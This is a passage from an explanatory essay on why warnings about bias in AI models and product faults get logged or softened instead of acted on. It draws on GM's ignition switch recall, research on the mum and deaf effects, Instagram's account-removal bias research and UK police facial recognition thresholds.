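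The engineers then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating for "This issue is irrelevant to my work in the division" was 2.89, close to the middle. The 19% of engineers who remembered being taught as undergraduates about responsibilities to public welfare scored 0.86 points lower than those who didn't, after adjustment for education, experience, sex, race and birthplace. The difference was 1.00 for training in ethical responsibilities and 0.76 for training in the social consequences of design.

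An engineer can accept that a problem is part of the job and still not want to report it. The engineers tended to agree that reporting would be outside their comfort zone, with an average score of 3.54. Training had a weaker link to this discomfort with reporting. Those with training scored between 0.14 and 0.47 points lower, but none of these differences was significant at the 5% level.

Those results combine all four versions, so they aren't specific to skin tone. Engineers who read the skin-tone version rated the issue about as relevant as those who read the toxic materials version did, but with roughly 30 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point. Engineers rated the sexual harassment version 0.84 points higher on irrelevance than the toxic materials version, a significant difference.

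An invented case let the researchers give everyone the same problem, and because they assigned its versions at random, they can attribute differences in ratings between versions to the wording. But they did not assign the training, and engineers who already cared about public welfare may have been more likely to take such a course. They may also have been more likely to remember it, since the engineers had finished their highest degree about nine years earlier on average. The ratings are also opinions about an imaginary boss, and the Amsterdam experiment showed that people can act very differently from how they predict they will.

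The scenario also leaves out two common reasons for silence, which are doubt that anything is wrong and the belief that someone else will report it. Falsified data leave little doubt, and every version ended by telling the engineer, "You are the only one who knows this information." In a real team, several people may have seen the scanner's results. A follow-up could give half the engineers that sentence and tell the other half that four teammates had seen the same data, then ask them all whether they would report it. If the trained engineers were just as ready as the others to leave the reporting to those teammates, teaching engineers that bias is their job would not be enough to get it reported.

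## When writing a concern down takes the place of raising it

An engineer may accept that the women's ratio of 0.70 is their problem, know that nobody else has raised it, and still stop at the monitoring log, because writing the entry feels like reporting it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. My duty is to inform the people responsible for the model.
2. The log is open to them.
3. So I have done my duty.

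Premise 1 is debatable, because the only person who understands a fault may owe others more than notice of it. Premise 2 is a bigger problem. It is true if "open" means only that the head of product has permission to view the log, but the conclusion requires the head of product to learn of the disparity, and permission doesn't ensure that when nobody has to read the entries. Suppose the log gains 300 entries a month and the head of product looks at ten of them at random. This entry then has a one in 30 chance of reaching someone who can pause the model, so it is about one-thirtieth as useful as a direct message.

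Premise 2 holds in some workplaces. Airline pilots write faults in the aircraft's technical log, and maintenance staff must fix each fault, or defer it under set rules, before the plane flies again. A pilot who makes an entry has therefore informed the people responsible. The premise can also hold by habit, if the head of product happens to read every entry, but only until that person goes on leave or changes jobs. An engineer who is unsure whether the premise holds could check when someone with authority last replied to an entry.

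### Why an entry feels like enough

Finding a disparity is uncomfortable, and writing it down may relieve the discomfort. Psychologists have studied a stronger effect called moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people more willing to do something worse afterwards. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that students who had been given a chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were then more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. An engineer who has logged a gender gap might similarly feel that they have already shown they oppose bias.

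The evidence for moral licensing is mixed. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, about 62% of people who have just done something good would then behave worse than the average person who hasn't. But a year earlier, the same researchers and a colleague had tried three times to reproduce results from a well-known paper on the effect and failed each time. In *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalysed the literature and found an effect of either 0.18 or about zero, depending on how they corrected for missing negative results.

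The relief of logging a concern could keep an engineer from raising it even if moral licensing turned out not to exist, because people stop thinking about tasks they believe they have finished. A company could test this by having half of a group of engineers log an invented disparity and the other half only read about it, then counting how many in each half write to the head of product.

A dated entry also protects the engineer who wrote it, because it shifts any later questions to everyone else who had access to the log. An email to the head of product would protect the engineer better, but it would mean an awkward conversation that week. The entry can also backfire, since it proves that the engineer knew about the bias.

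Forms offer another kind of relief because people can finish them. Ali and colleagues use the term "decoupling" for cases where a company adopts a policy, or even follows it, without much effect on the outcome the policy was meant to change. One of their interviewees recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, who asked whether the threshold they had to meet was 80% or 85%. The question is reasonable for someone with a launch date, but it turns an open problem into a box to tick. An engineer can truthfully tick a box labeled "fairness tested" whether the test produced a ratio of 0.70 or 1.00.

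Finally, people get used to a fault they have recorded many times. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no such damage. Engineers measured the damage, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. Because shuttles kept returning safely, similar damage on later flights looked like something they already understood.

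Nobody had hidden the damage. Engineers documented it and took it through formal reviews before launches, and each review that accepted it became a precedent for the next. After worse damage in 1985, a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. (On the night before the last launch, engineers did object to managers, who overruled them.)

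A biased model can come to seem normal in the same way. Monitoring tools can contribute because they often compare this week's results with a baseline from the model's launch. If the ratio was 0.70 at launch and is 0.70 now, the dashboard shows no change. An engineer who wants to pause the model in week 20 also has to explain why nobody objected during the first 19 weeks.

### Model cards, checklists, registers and tickets

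Companies that build AI have several standard places to record a disparity. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed one of the best known, the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and gives its intended uses and its results for different groups. The sections most relevant to bias, those on limitations and evaluation, are often blank. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that developers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face usually described how they had trained the model but were much less likely to fill in these sections.

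A checklist at least makes it easy to see when an item has been left blank. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. They found that a checklist could formalise ad hoc processes and empower people who push for fairness on their own initiative. An engineer who raises the 0.70 ratio because item 12 requires it looks less like a troublemaker than one who brings it up unprompted. This lowers c in the decision rule, the personal cost of speaking.

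The same study warned that people may misuse checklists that don't meet practitioners' needs. A general-purpose checklist can also be too vague to use. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, took up this problem by looking at how practitioners adapt a checklist to their own work. Someone who has only opened the log can answer yes to "Have you considered fairness?", but "Who decided that a ratio of 0.70 was acceptable, and when?" is harder to answer without talking to somebody.

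Business priorities also affect what these documents contain. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues studied 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies. The teams had trouble choosing measures, deciding which groups to compare and finding data, and commercial pressure led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. Such a team could complete every field of a fairness report without comparing women over 50 with men.

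Risk registers and tickets tend to fail later, after somebody has written the problem down properly. A register lists known risks, each with a score, an owner and a status. The status "accepted" can mean that a director weighed the harm and decided to tolerate it, or that the owner wanted the item off the agenda. Some teams use ticket software that closes any ticket nobody has touched for a few months. A ticket about the gender gap then counts as closed in the team's statistics, although the model hasn't changed.

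There is little research on whether documents such as datasheets and model cards change decisions. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave engineers a problematic dataset, some of them with a datasheet describing it. The result, stated in the title, is evidence about noticing a problem, which comes well before telling anyone. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose somewhat. People outside a company may therefore act on a model card, but here they acted by downloading the model. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure includes auditors whose clients ignored only one suggestion, but it shows that even a report commissioned from a specialist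 can end up as only a record.

### General Motors' ignition switch

This example comes from the car industry because no investigation has traced a biased model in comparable detail, from the first log entry to the last. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars, the ignition switch turned too easily. A knock to the key ring could move it from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was at full speed, cutting the engine, power steering and power brakes, and preventing the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, more than a decade after test drivers first complained. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) puts the number of deaths attributed to the switch at more than 100.

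GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Valukas said that GM engineers knew about the stalling from the time the Cobalt went into production but did not consider it a safety issue. Those who investigated it in 2004 and 2005 didn't know the airbags depended on the position of the key. They classed the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue, reasoning that a driver could still steer a stalled car.

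Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes a February 2005 notice that accurately told dealers, but not car owners, about the weak switch and the risk of a stall. The next day, a committee saw a presentation with two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM had put engineers from different vehicle systems on that committee so that they would spot knock-on effects, but nobody connected the fault to the airbags.

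The "convenience" label mattered more than anything in the description because it let GM's committees debate whether a repair was worth the money. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that the label "directly impacted the level of urgency". Similarly, an engineer who files the 0.70 ratio under "data quality" instead of "possible discrimination" may send it to people who are allowed to put it off.

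*The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's transcript of Valukas's appearance before Congress, describes a May 2005 request for a plug to narrow the slot in the key. An executive whom a congressman identified as the car's chief engineer made the request, calling the plug the only really quick solution. The team then planned to introduce a redesigned key, followed by a stronger switch. Valukas said the committees in charge "didn't do what they said they were going to do". The redesigned key arrived in 2009.

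Mary Barra, who became GM's chief executive in 2014, told Valukas that staff called this the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting nods to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", arms crossed and pointing outwards at other people, to show that the responsibility belonged to someone else. Jennings and Trautman recount that Valukas often couldn't establish who had sat on a committee, let alone who had made a decision, because the committees rarely kept minutes. Unlike the engineer with the log, many GM employees did raise the problem, and one wrote to engineers and managers in 2005 that it was a serious safety issue and might need a big recall. But once a committee had discussed the switch, everyone present could feel that it was being dealt with.

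GM's response to airbag failures in the Chevrolet Cobalt is a clear example of recording a problem instead of acting on it. In 2007, the US car safety regulator, NHTSA, mentioned to GM staff that Cobalt airbags were failing to inflate. GM's product investigators didn't pursue it, and the company assigned another investigator to keep a chart of the crashes. According to Valukas, he gathered information for years, and "nothing else was taking place" until 2009. If anyone had asked what GM was doing about the airbags, the company could have truthfully answered that someone was tracking the crashes.

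According to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), GM also had a 2007 police report that suggested a link between the switched-off ignition and the airbags. The report sat in the legal department for about six years, and a congressman said at the hearing that only one person, a legal assistant, had opened the file in that time.

Some critics think Valukas let GM off lightly. The Center for Auto Safety, in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014), accused him of leaving out material showing that senior management regarded stalling as a safety defect. Congresswoman Diana DeGette pointed out that GM had recalled about 15,000 other vehicles for stalling in 2004. If the critics are right, the "convenience" label was more a way to avoid an expensive recall than an honest mistake. Either way, GM's staff had written down most of what they needed to know years before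 the company acted.

### Writing with a lawsuit in mind

GM's staff had reasons to be wary of writing things down. In 1973 Edward Ivey, a junior GM engineer, estimated that deaths from fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car, assuming 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each. An in-house lawyer found Ivey's memo in 1981 and noted that it was potentially among the most harmful documents GM could ever have to produce. GM told courts that the memo reflected only Ivey's own thinking, until the lawyer's note came out in a Florida case in 1998 and ruined that defence. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The courts later cut the award to about $1.2 billion.

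A company can respond to this by fixing dangerous cars or by being careful what it writes. In 2008 GM trained employees to "write smart". According to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*, GM suggested in a presentation that they replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter", "safety" with "potential safety implications" and "defect" with "does not perform to design". Staff were already avoiding the word "stall". CNN reported that product investigators removed it from a 2005 draft bulletin to dealers. The quality manager who wrote the draft told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word, and others confirmed the worry that it might attract NHTSA's attention.

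Some advice on wording is sound. An engineer who has measured a ratio of 0.70 should write "disparity", not "the model is sexist". The 2008 training also reasonably warned against speculation. Removing "stall" was different because the word was accurate, and the objection to it was that the regulator might understand it. One useful way to test any suggested wording is to ask whether the same people would still read the entry and understand how serious it is.

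Fear of lawsuits can also stop people from writing anything down. Several GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any. Valukas found no lawyer who had given that instruction and no document containing it. He compared the supposed instruction to an urban myth, which employees had passed on for years.

Lawyers can affect records more directly through legal privilege, which lets a client keep communications made to get legal advice confidential. People need this protection so they can tell their lawyers the truth. In American law it protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into an email doesn't make the ratio of 0.70 secret. But a company that wants to preserve privilege will limit who sees the email, which can keep the finding from the engineer who could retrain the model.

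In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had told Congress that company lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality. The employees said the company had suggested that researchers involve lawyers so that privilege would cover their work, or write more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Meta denied suppressing research. It said the claims rested on a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that part of the business since 2022. The allegations are about child safety, but a researcher who found bias in a model could receive the same advice.

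A company can be more cautious still and never compare men's and women's shortlisting rates, so that it has no ratio to hand over in court. But ignorance is a weak defence, because American employers can be liable for a disparity they never intended. A record would also prove that the company knew. GM's outside lawyers warned it about punitive damages because it had arguably done nothing about the switch for nine years. Suppose a discrimination suit would cost $4 million if the company hadn't known about the disparity and $10 million if it had known and done nothing. Testing and then ignoring the result would add $6 million, while testing and fixing the model might prevent the suit. On these invented figures, a lawyer who expects managers to ignore the result has a financial reason to advise against the test, though the women would lose just as many places either way.

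### How a faulty switch differs from a biased model

GM's ignition switch took much less force to turn than the company's own specification required, and anyone with the right instrument could have confirmed that in an afternoon. A hiring model usually has no agreed specification for fairness, so even an engineer who measures it perfectly may still have to argue about whether a result of 0.70 is a fault.

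Outsiders also have a better chance of catching a bad switch. Drivers know when their car has stalled, and fatal crashes bring in the police. An investigator for the family of a woman who died in a Cobalt found the fault by taking two switches apart and comparing them. But an applicant rejected by a model can't inspect it and doesn't know how it scored anyone else. The engineer's log may be the only place where the disparity is visible, so it matters more if the finding stays there.

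A biased hiring model is in one respect easier to deal with than GM's faulty switches. By the end of March 2014, GM had 2.19 million cars that needed new switches. A company that runs its own hiring model can often turn it off the same day if it has another way to screen applicants, so it has less excuse for delay.

### The case for keeping records

Engineers should still write things down, because some of GM's delay came from missing or misleading records. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one but didn't change the part number. Investigators then spent years wondering why crash data differed so much between older and newer cars that supposedly had the same switch. He told them he had never changed it, which a new part number would have disproved. A quality engineer handled the form recording the change, but Valukas told Congress that this person's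 job was only to check that the boxes were filled in. Neither GM nor the supplier could find the paperwork for the original approval in 2002.

The equivalent for a model is retraining it without changing its version number. If the ratio then rises from 0.70 to 0.85, nobody can tell whether the model or the applicants changed. Old switches remain in old cars, but an old model is lost once somebody overwrites its file.

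A good entry therefore includes the model's version, the dates and the counts behind the ratio, so that a reader can check whether chance could explain the gap. It should also state whom the engineer told and what that person decided, which is hard to fill in without telling someone. The company also needs to keep the applications for as long as the law allows, because if it later accepts that the model was unfair, it will need them to work out which of the 3,440 rejected women should be reconsidered.

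## How warnings are softened or ignored on the way up

The hiring company's monitoring log can't show whether the engineer who recorded the ratio of 0.70 told anyone about it. The engineer may have told the team lead, who passed on a milder version to a director, who decided to do nothing. The model would still be running and the entry would still have no reply beneath it, so an auditor who opened the log would probably conclude that the engineer had kept quiet.

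The difference matters because q in the decision rule, the chance that speaking leads to a fix, depends on what other people do with the warning. Suppose there is a 50% chance that managers pass a warning on in a form a director can use, and a 40% chance that the director then acts. Then q is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the value at which the engineer in the original example stayed silent. If the company persuaded every engineer to speak anyway, four out of five warnings would still not lead to a fix. If managers instead passed on every warning in that form, q would rise to 0.4 and the engineer would speak without being persuaded.

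### The mum effect and the deaf effect

The mum effect is people's reluctance to pass on bad news. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) describes it as a robust research finding. The deaf effect is decision-makers' failure to act on bad news they have received, whether because they don't take it in or because they understand it and overrule it. Much of the research on the two effects together comes from software projects that kept running long after somebody knew they were failing.

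Keil (1998), in *Blowing the Whistle*, interviewed 42 information-systems auditors by telephone and asked roughly 30 of them whether anyone had blown the whistle on a troubled project. In an earlier survey, auditors had agreed that detecting and reporting runaway projects was part of their role (an average score of 4.13 out of 5). Many were still unwilling to do it. One said that telling an executive vice president to end a favourite project would probably be "career suicide".

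Another auditor asked a manager how they could continue when so much was going wrong, and the manager answered that continuing was their job. Without the manager's support, the auditor didn't raise the concern any higher, so it would look to the company's directors as if the auditor had said nothing.

Other auditors did reach senior people but got nowhere. One thought that executives hadn't believed the warning because the head of information systems, the operations manager and the project manager were all telling them something different. Another reported serious weaknesses at a company with a very small audit department. Managers promised to study the issue and set up a task force, but "never really went after it". Some warnings worked. An auditor who feared that a new system could crash the company's core business went to the audit director, and together they got the project stopped.

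Keil's study can't show how often either effect occurs, because the auditors volunteered for the interviews and each chose one project to discuss. The failing projects were wasting the company's own money, which gave executives a reason to act once they believed the report. A hiring model that rejects too many women may not cost the company anything its executives notice.

Experiments give a better idea of what causes people to hold back bad news. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) proposed a model of this reluctance and tested it for reports inside and outside the organisation. The model builds on a simple chain in which people decide whether the bad news ought to be reported, then whether reporting it is their own responsibility, and these judgments affect how willing they are to report it. Smith and Keil (2003) suggested further influences, including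 time pressure, in a theoretical paper with no new data.

*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) then tested how time pressure and blame affect willingness to report. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) describes the full design. 159 students imagined working on a software product with a serious defect in one of its two core modules. For some students, an outside vendor had built the faulty module; for others, it was their own responsibility. Delivery was either one month or 12 months away. Students were more willing to report the defect when the vendor was to blame. A close deadline also made them more willing, but only indirectly, through the earlier steps in the chain.

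The students were 23 on average and were describing what they would do, which the Amsterdam experiment showed can be very different from what people do. If the results carry over, engineers are less likely to escalate bias in a deployed model that their own company built, because the engineer who finds the disparity may have helped to build the model and no delivery date makes the problem urgent. An engineer could make it seem more urgent by writing that the next batch will add another 240 women to the gap.

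In a role-playing experiment, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson studied how decision-makers respond to bad news about a project (*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, 2006). The decision-makers were willing to change course when they saw the message as relevant. How relevant it seemed depended on the credibility and gender of the person reporting it.

In *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, which drew on three laboratory experiments and a case study, Cuellar (2009) found that decision-makers tended to dismiss bad news as irrelevant when they didn't find the reporter credible and thought the risk of failure was low. An illusion of control made this more likely, as did a workplace that people saw as highly political. In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues,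 2014), men were less likely than women to perceive risk and more likely to ignore bad news.

A disparity in a hiring model is hard to present as a serious risk or a credible warning. The model fills vacancies on time, so the project doesn't look like it's failing, and an engineer loses credibility when the last few gaps they reported in small samples turned out to be chance.

### Three accurate summaries

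Bad news can also fade without anyone suppressing it. In a large company, the person who can pause a model may know it only from a line in somebody else's report. In the invented hiring company, a warning might go through these versions:

| From | To | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Team lead | "Women are shortlisted at 0.70 of the men's rate. I don't know why. Do we pause the model?" |
| Team lead | Engineering manager | "Women's shortlisting rate is below the four-fifths benchmark. We're looking into the cause." |
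| Engineering manager | Head of engineering | "Fairness checks found differences between some groups. The team is investigating." |
| Head of engineering | Head of product | "Some variation, being monitored." |

Nobody in the table has lied. The team lead left out the question about pausing because it seemed premature before anyone knew the cause. The engineering manager had to fit a dozen items on one page. "Being monitored" is also true, because the dashboard still records the ratio every week. But the head of product, who could pause the model, doesn't know that anyone has asked for a pause. The same four words would also describe a harmless ratio of 0.97.

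To make a decision, the head of product needs to know which group is affected, how large the gap is, that it grows with every batch, and that an engineer wants an answer. Suppose each summary has an 80% chance of keeping each of these facts. Each fact then has a 51% chance of getting through three summaries (0.8³), and all four have only a 7% chance if each is kept or lost independently. But a careful manager would keep several and a careless one would drop several, so 7% is probably too low. The mum effect makes matters worse because people are most likely to drop what the reader least wants to hear, which here is the request to pause.

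Some evidence suggests that reports tend to be more optimistic than the facts justify. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites a 2007 study by Snow and colleagues in which more than 60% of the project status reports examined were biased, generally towards optimism. That figure doesn't measure how inaccurate the average report was.

A warning about HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, didn't reach everyone before the site failed badly at its launch on October 1, 2013. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* reports that outside consultants gave a clear warning in late March and that some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing as late as September that the project was on track. After the launch, a White House spokesman said nobody had anticipated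 the size and scope of the problems.

### Instagram's account-removal rules

According to some Instagram staff, managers understood a warning about racial bias and told the people who had raised it to stop. NBC News' *Facebook ignored racial bias research, employees say* (July 2020) describes research that began in mid-2019 at Facebook, Instagram's owner. The researchers were studying proposed rules for the automated system that removes accounts for bullying and other offences. Under those rules, American users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to have their accounts disabled automatically than those whose activity suggested they were white. NBC's sources were two current employees and one former employee, all anonymous.

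The employees said that managers who heard about the finding told the researchers to stop studying racial bias in the system and not to share the results with colleagues. According to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, more than half a dozen other current and former employees told NBC that management had repeatedly dismissed internal research on racial bias in moderation.

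Facebook gave a different account, saying it had put the work on hold because the research method was flawed, according to The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users*. Alex Schultz, a vice president, told The Hill that the company had not "ignored research" and had set additional standards to analyse bias rigorously and ethically. A spokeswoman said Facebook was working with other companies on how to responsibly measure its products' effects by race.

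The objection to the method is reasonable, because the researchers had to guess users' race from their behaviour, but random mistakes in those guesses make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose the rules would disable the accounts of 2 in every 1,000 Black users and 1 in every 1,000 white users, a true ratio of 2. If only 60% of the users labelled Black are Black and 95% of those labelled white are white, the measured rates are 1.6 and 1.05 per 1,000, and the ratio falls to 1.52.

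Other mistakes could exaggerate the disparity. If white users who post in a style that the bullying filter tends to flag are especially likely to be labeled "Black", the measured ratio will be too high. The 50% figure could therefore have been too high or too low, which was a good reason to repeat the study with a better method. But according to the employees, managers had forbidden that.

The warning may still have had some effect, since Instagram changed the rules before introducing them. The evidence therefore does not show that the company ignored it. But The Daily Beast reported that Instagram did not let its researchers test the new version, and without a test, Facebook had little basis for saying the change had removed the disparity.

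Retelling can also exaggerate a finding. NBC described a test of proposed rules, but the headline of Business Insider's *Black Instagram users were 50% more likely than white users* (2020) made it sound as if Instagram had already disabled accounts at those rates.

Facebook hired independent civil rights auditors in 2018 to study racial issues on its platform. According to the Press Herald, the auditors say the company did not tell them the details of research showing that its algorithms disproportionately harmed minorities. That research concerned which hate speech stayed online, and it became public through documents that former employee Frances Haugen had taken to Congress. More than two years after the research began, MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021) reported that Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, was looking into whether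 its platforms treated users differently by race.

### Facial recognition in Britain's police database

Police in Britain acted for about a month on a warning that their facial recognition software was biased. Forces use the software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera or a phone, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 such searches a month. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to work out who had known about the bias and when.

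The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, provides the system jointly with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). The ministry updated the search algorithm in 2021 and tested it in 2022. The new version returned seven times as many correct matches. Police forces kept using it, although its false matches were more common for women than for men and its performance varied between racial groups.

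In September 2024, police chiefs learned the results of a review that the Home Office had commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The system was more likely to suggest wrong matches in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) then ordered a higher match threshold, the similarity score a photo must reach before the system lists it as a possible match. According to the NPCC's own documents, this significantly reduced the bias.

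It also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. The Home Office published the laboratory's findings in December 2025, on the day it opened a public consultation on police use of facial recognition. If forces were already making 25,000 searches a month, they made about 350,000 between the reversal and publication.

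### What the threshold does to the errors

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reused pictures of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of other software and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos. In some searches, the database included a photo of the volunteer, which the system should have found. In the other searches, the database had no photo of the volunteer, so anyone the system listed was a false match.

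| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches, everyone | False matches, white women | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The false-match percentages are shares of the searches for people who weren't in the database. These errors put people at risk when the system wrongly lists their custody photos, because the police may then treat them as suspects. The people wrongly listed usually belong to the same demographic group as the person being searched for.

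Wilding and Boffey reported that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women "at certain settings". That fits the row for a threshold of 0.80, where the rates are 9.9% and 0.1%. The exact multiple is uncertain, because rounding alone would allow anything from about 65 to 200, and the test included only 60 Black women and 82 white women. At a threshold of 0.70 the multiple is only about five, but the results for Black women are far worse than at 0.80, with nearly three-quarters of their searches returning a false match. A summary that gives only the ratio would make 0.80 look like the more biased setting, even though it is less harmful.

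At a threshold of 0.90, the system made no false matches but missed more of the people it should have found. It missed 13% of Black volunteers, compared with 2% of Asian volunteers. Raising the threshold therefore protects people from becoming suspects by mistake, but it doesn't make the system treat all groups equally.

Wilding and Boffey could not find out which threshold the police use because the Home Office and the NPCC refused to say. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. On the laboratory's figures, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where roughly a tenth or more of the searches for Black women produced false matches. Yet the *Summary* says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances". Like "some variation, being monitored", the phrase leaves out which groups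 are affected and by how much.

The laboratory also calculated who would be falsely matched if the people in the pictures had the same mix of race and sex as people arrested by the police. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the top-ranked false matches, although they made up about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation.

In their complaint, the forces assume that the lost leads were worth having. On the laboratory's photos, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 loses only about 8% of the correct matches. If real searches followed the same pattern, the 14% that still produced a possible match would include nearly all the correct ones, so at most about 15% of searches could have produced a correct match before the change. Searches that returned only the wrong people would then account for about 41 of the 42 percentage points lost.

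Real searches are harder than the laboratory's, however, because its pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while a doorbell camera may catch half a blurred face. A poor picture of the right person can easily score below a high threshold, so the forces probably did lose some good leads. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many, but the police could have measured this by re-running a few hundred searches from solved cases at both thresholds.

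### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office argues that the algorithm doesn't make decisions, because a trained operator looks at every possible match and an investigating officer then reviews it. Both must treat the match as intelligence, meaning a lead that needs other evidence to support it. The Home Office says these safeguards were in place before the laboratory's report. The police have since reissued the training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system. According to the NPCC's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, though nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

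DWP relied on the same argument for its fraud model, and the argument depends on how well the human checks work. In November 2026 the inspectorate reported on the checks police make on searches of the kind described here, known as retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators did too little to confirm a match before acting on it, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. The findings show that the police can't count on the checks to cancel out the bias, though not that the checks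 usually fail.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The police might answer that catching a rapist is more than a convenience. That argument would be stronger if they had counted the correct matches lost at the higher threshold.

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), met the Home Office and police bodies regularly but did not learn of the bias until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told". The statement did not accuse the Home Office of breaking a legal duty to report the problem.

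Another watchdog, the biometrics commissioner, was missing for much of that time. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the post had been vacant for just under a year when William Webster took it up in November 2025. Webster responded to the findings by calling for timely publication of relevant research and for regulators to be told promptly about any known risk of bias.

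Forces may have been able to reduce bias without losing leads. The police database was running version 5.5 of the software when the current version was 5.9. The vendor, Cognitec, said in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias. Cognitec has an interest in saying so, but testing the claim would have been easier than replacing the whole system.

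The Home Office chose to replace the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested one from another company, Idemia, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected the new system to be operational in 2026. The system is late, and police forces will be able to roll it out from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, 2026.

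The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also describes government plans for a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and for a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using a technology.

Someone will still need to defend the threshold with the new algorithm. The Home Office says the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". If forces find that those settings produce too few leads, they could again ask for a lower threshold.

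### Who knew and who could act

| | Instagram | Police database |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Researchers and their managers, in 2019 | The Home Office from 2022, police chiefs from September 2024 |
| Who could act | Facebook's management | The Home Office and the NPCC |
| What stopped the warning | By staff accounts, an order to end the research and not share it | Forces' complaints about losing leads |
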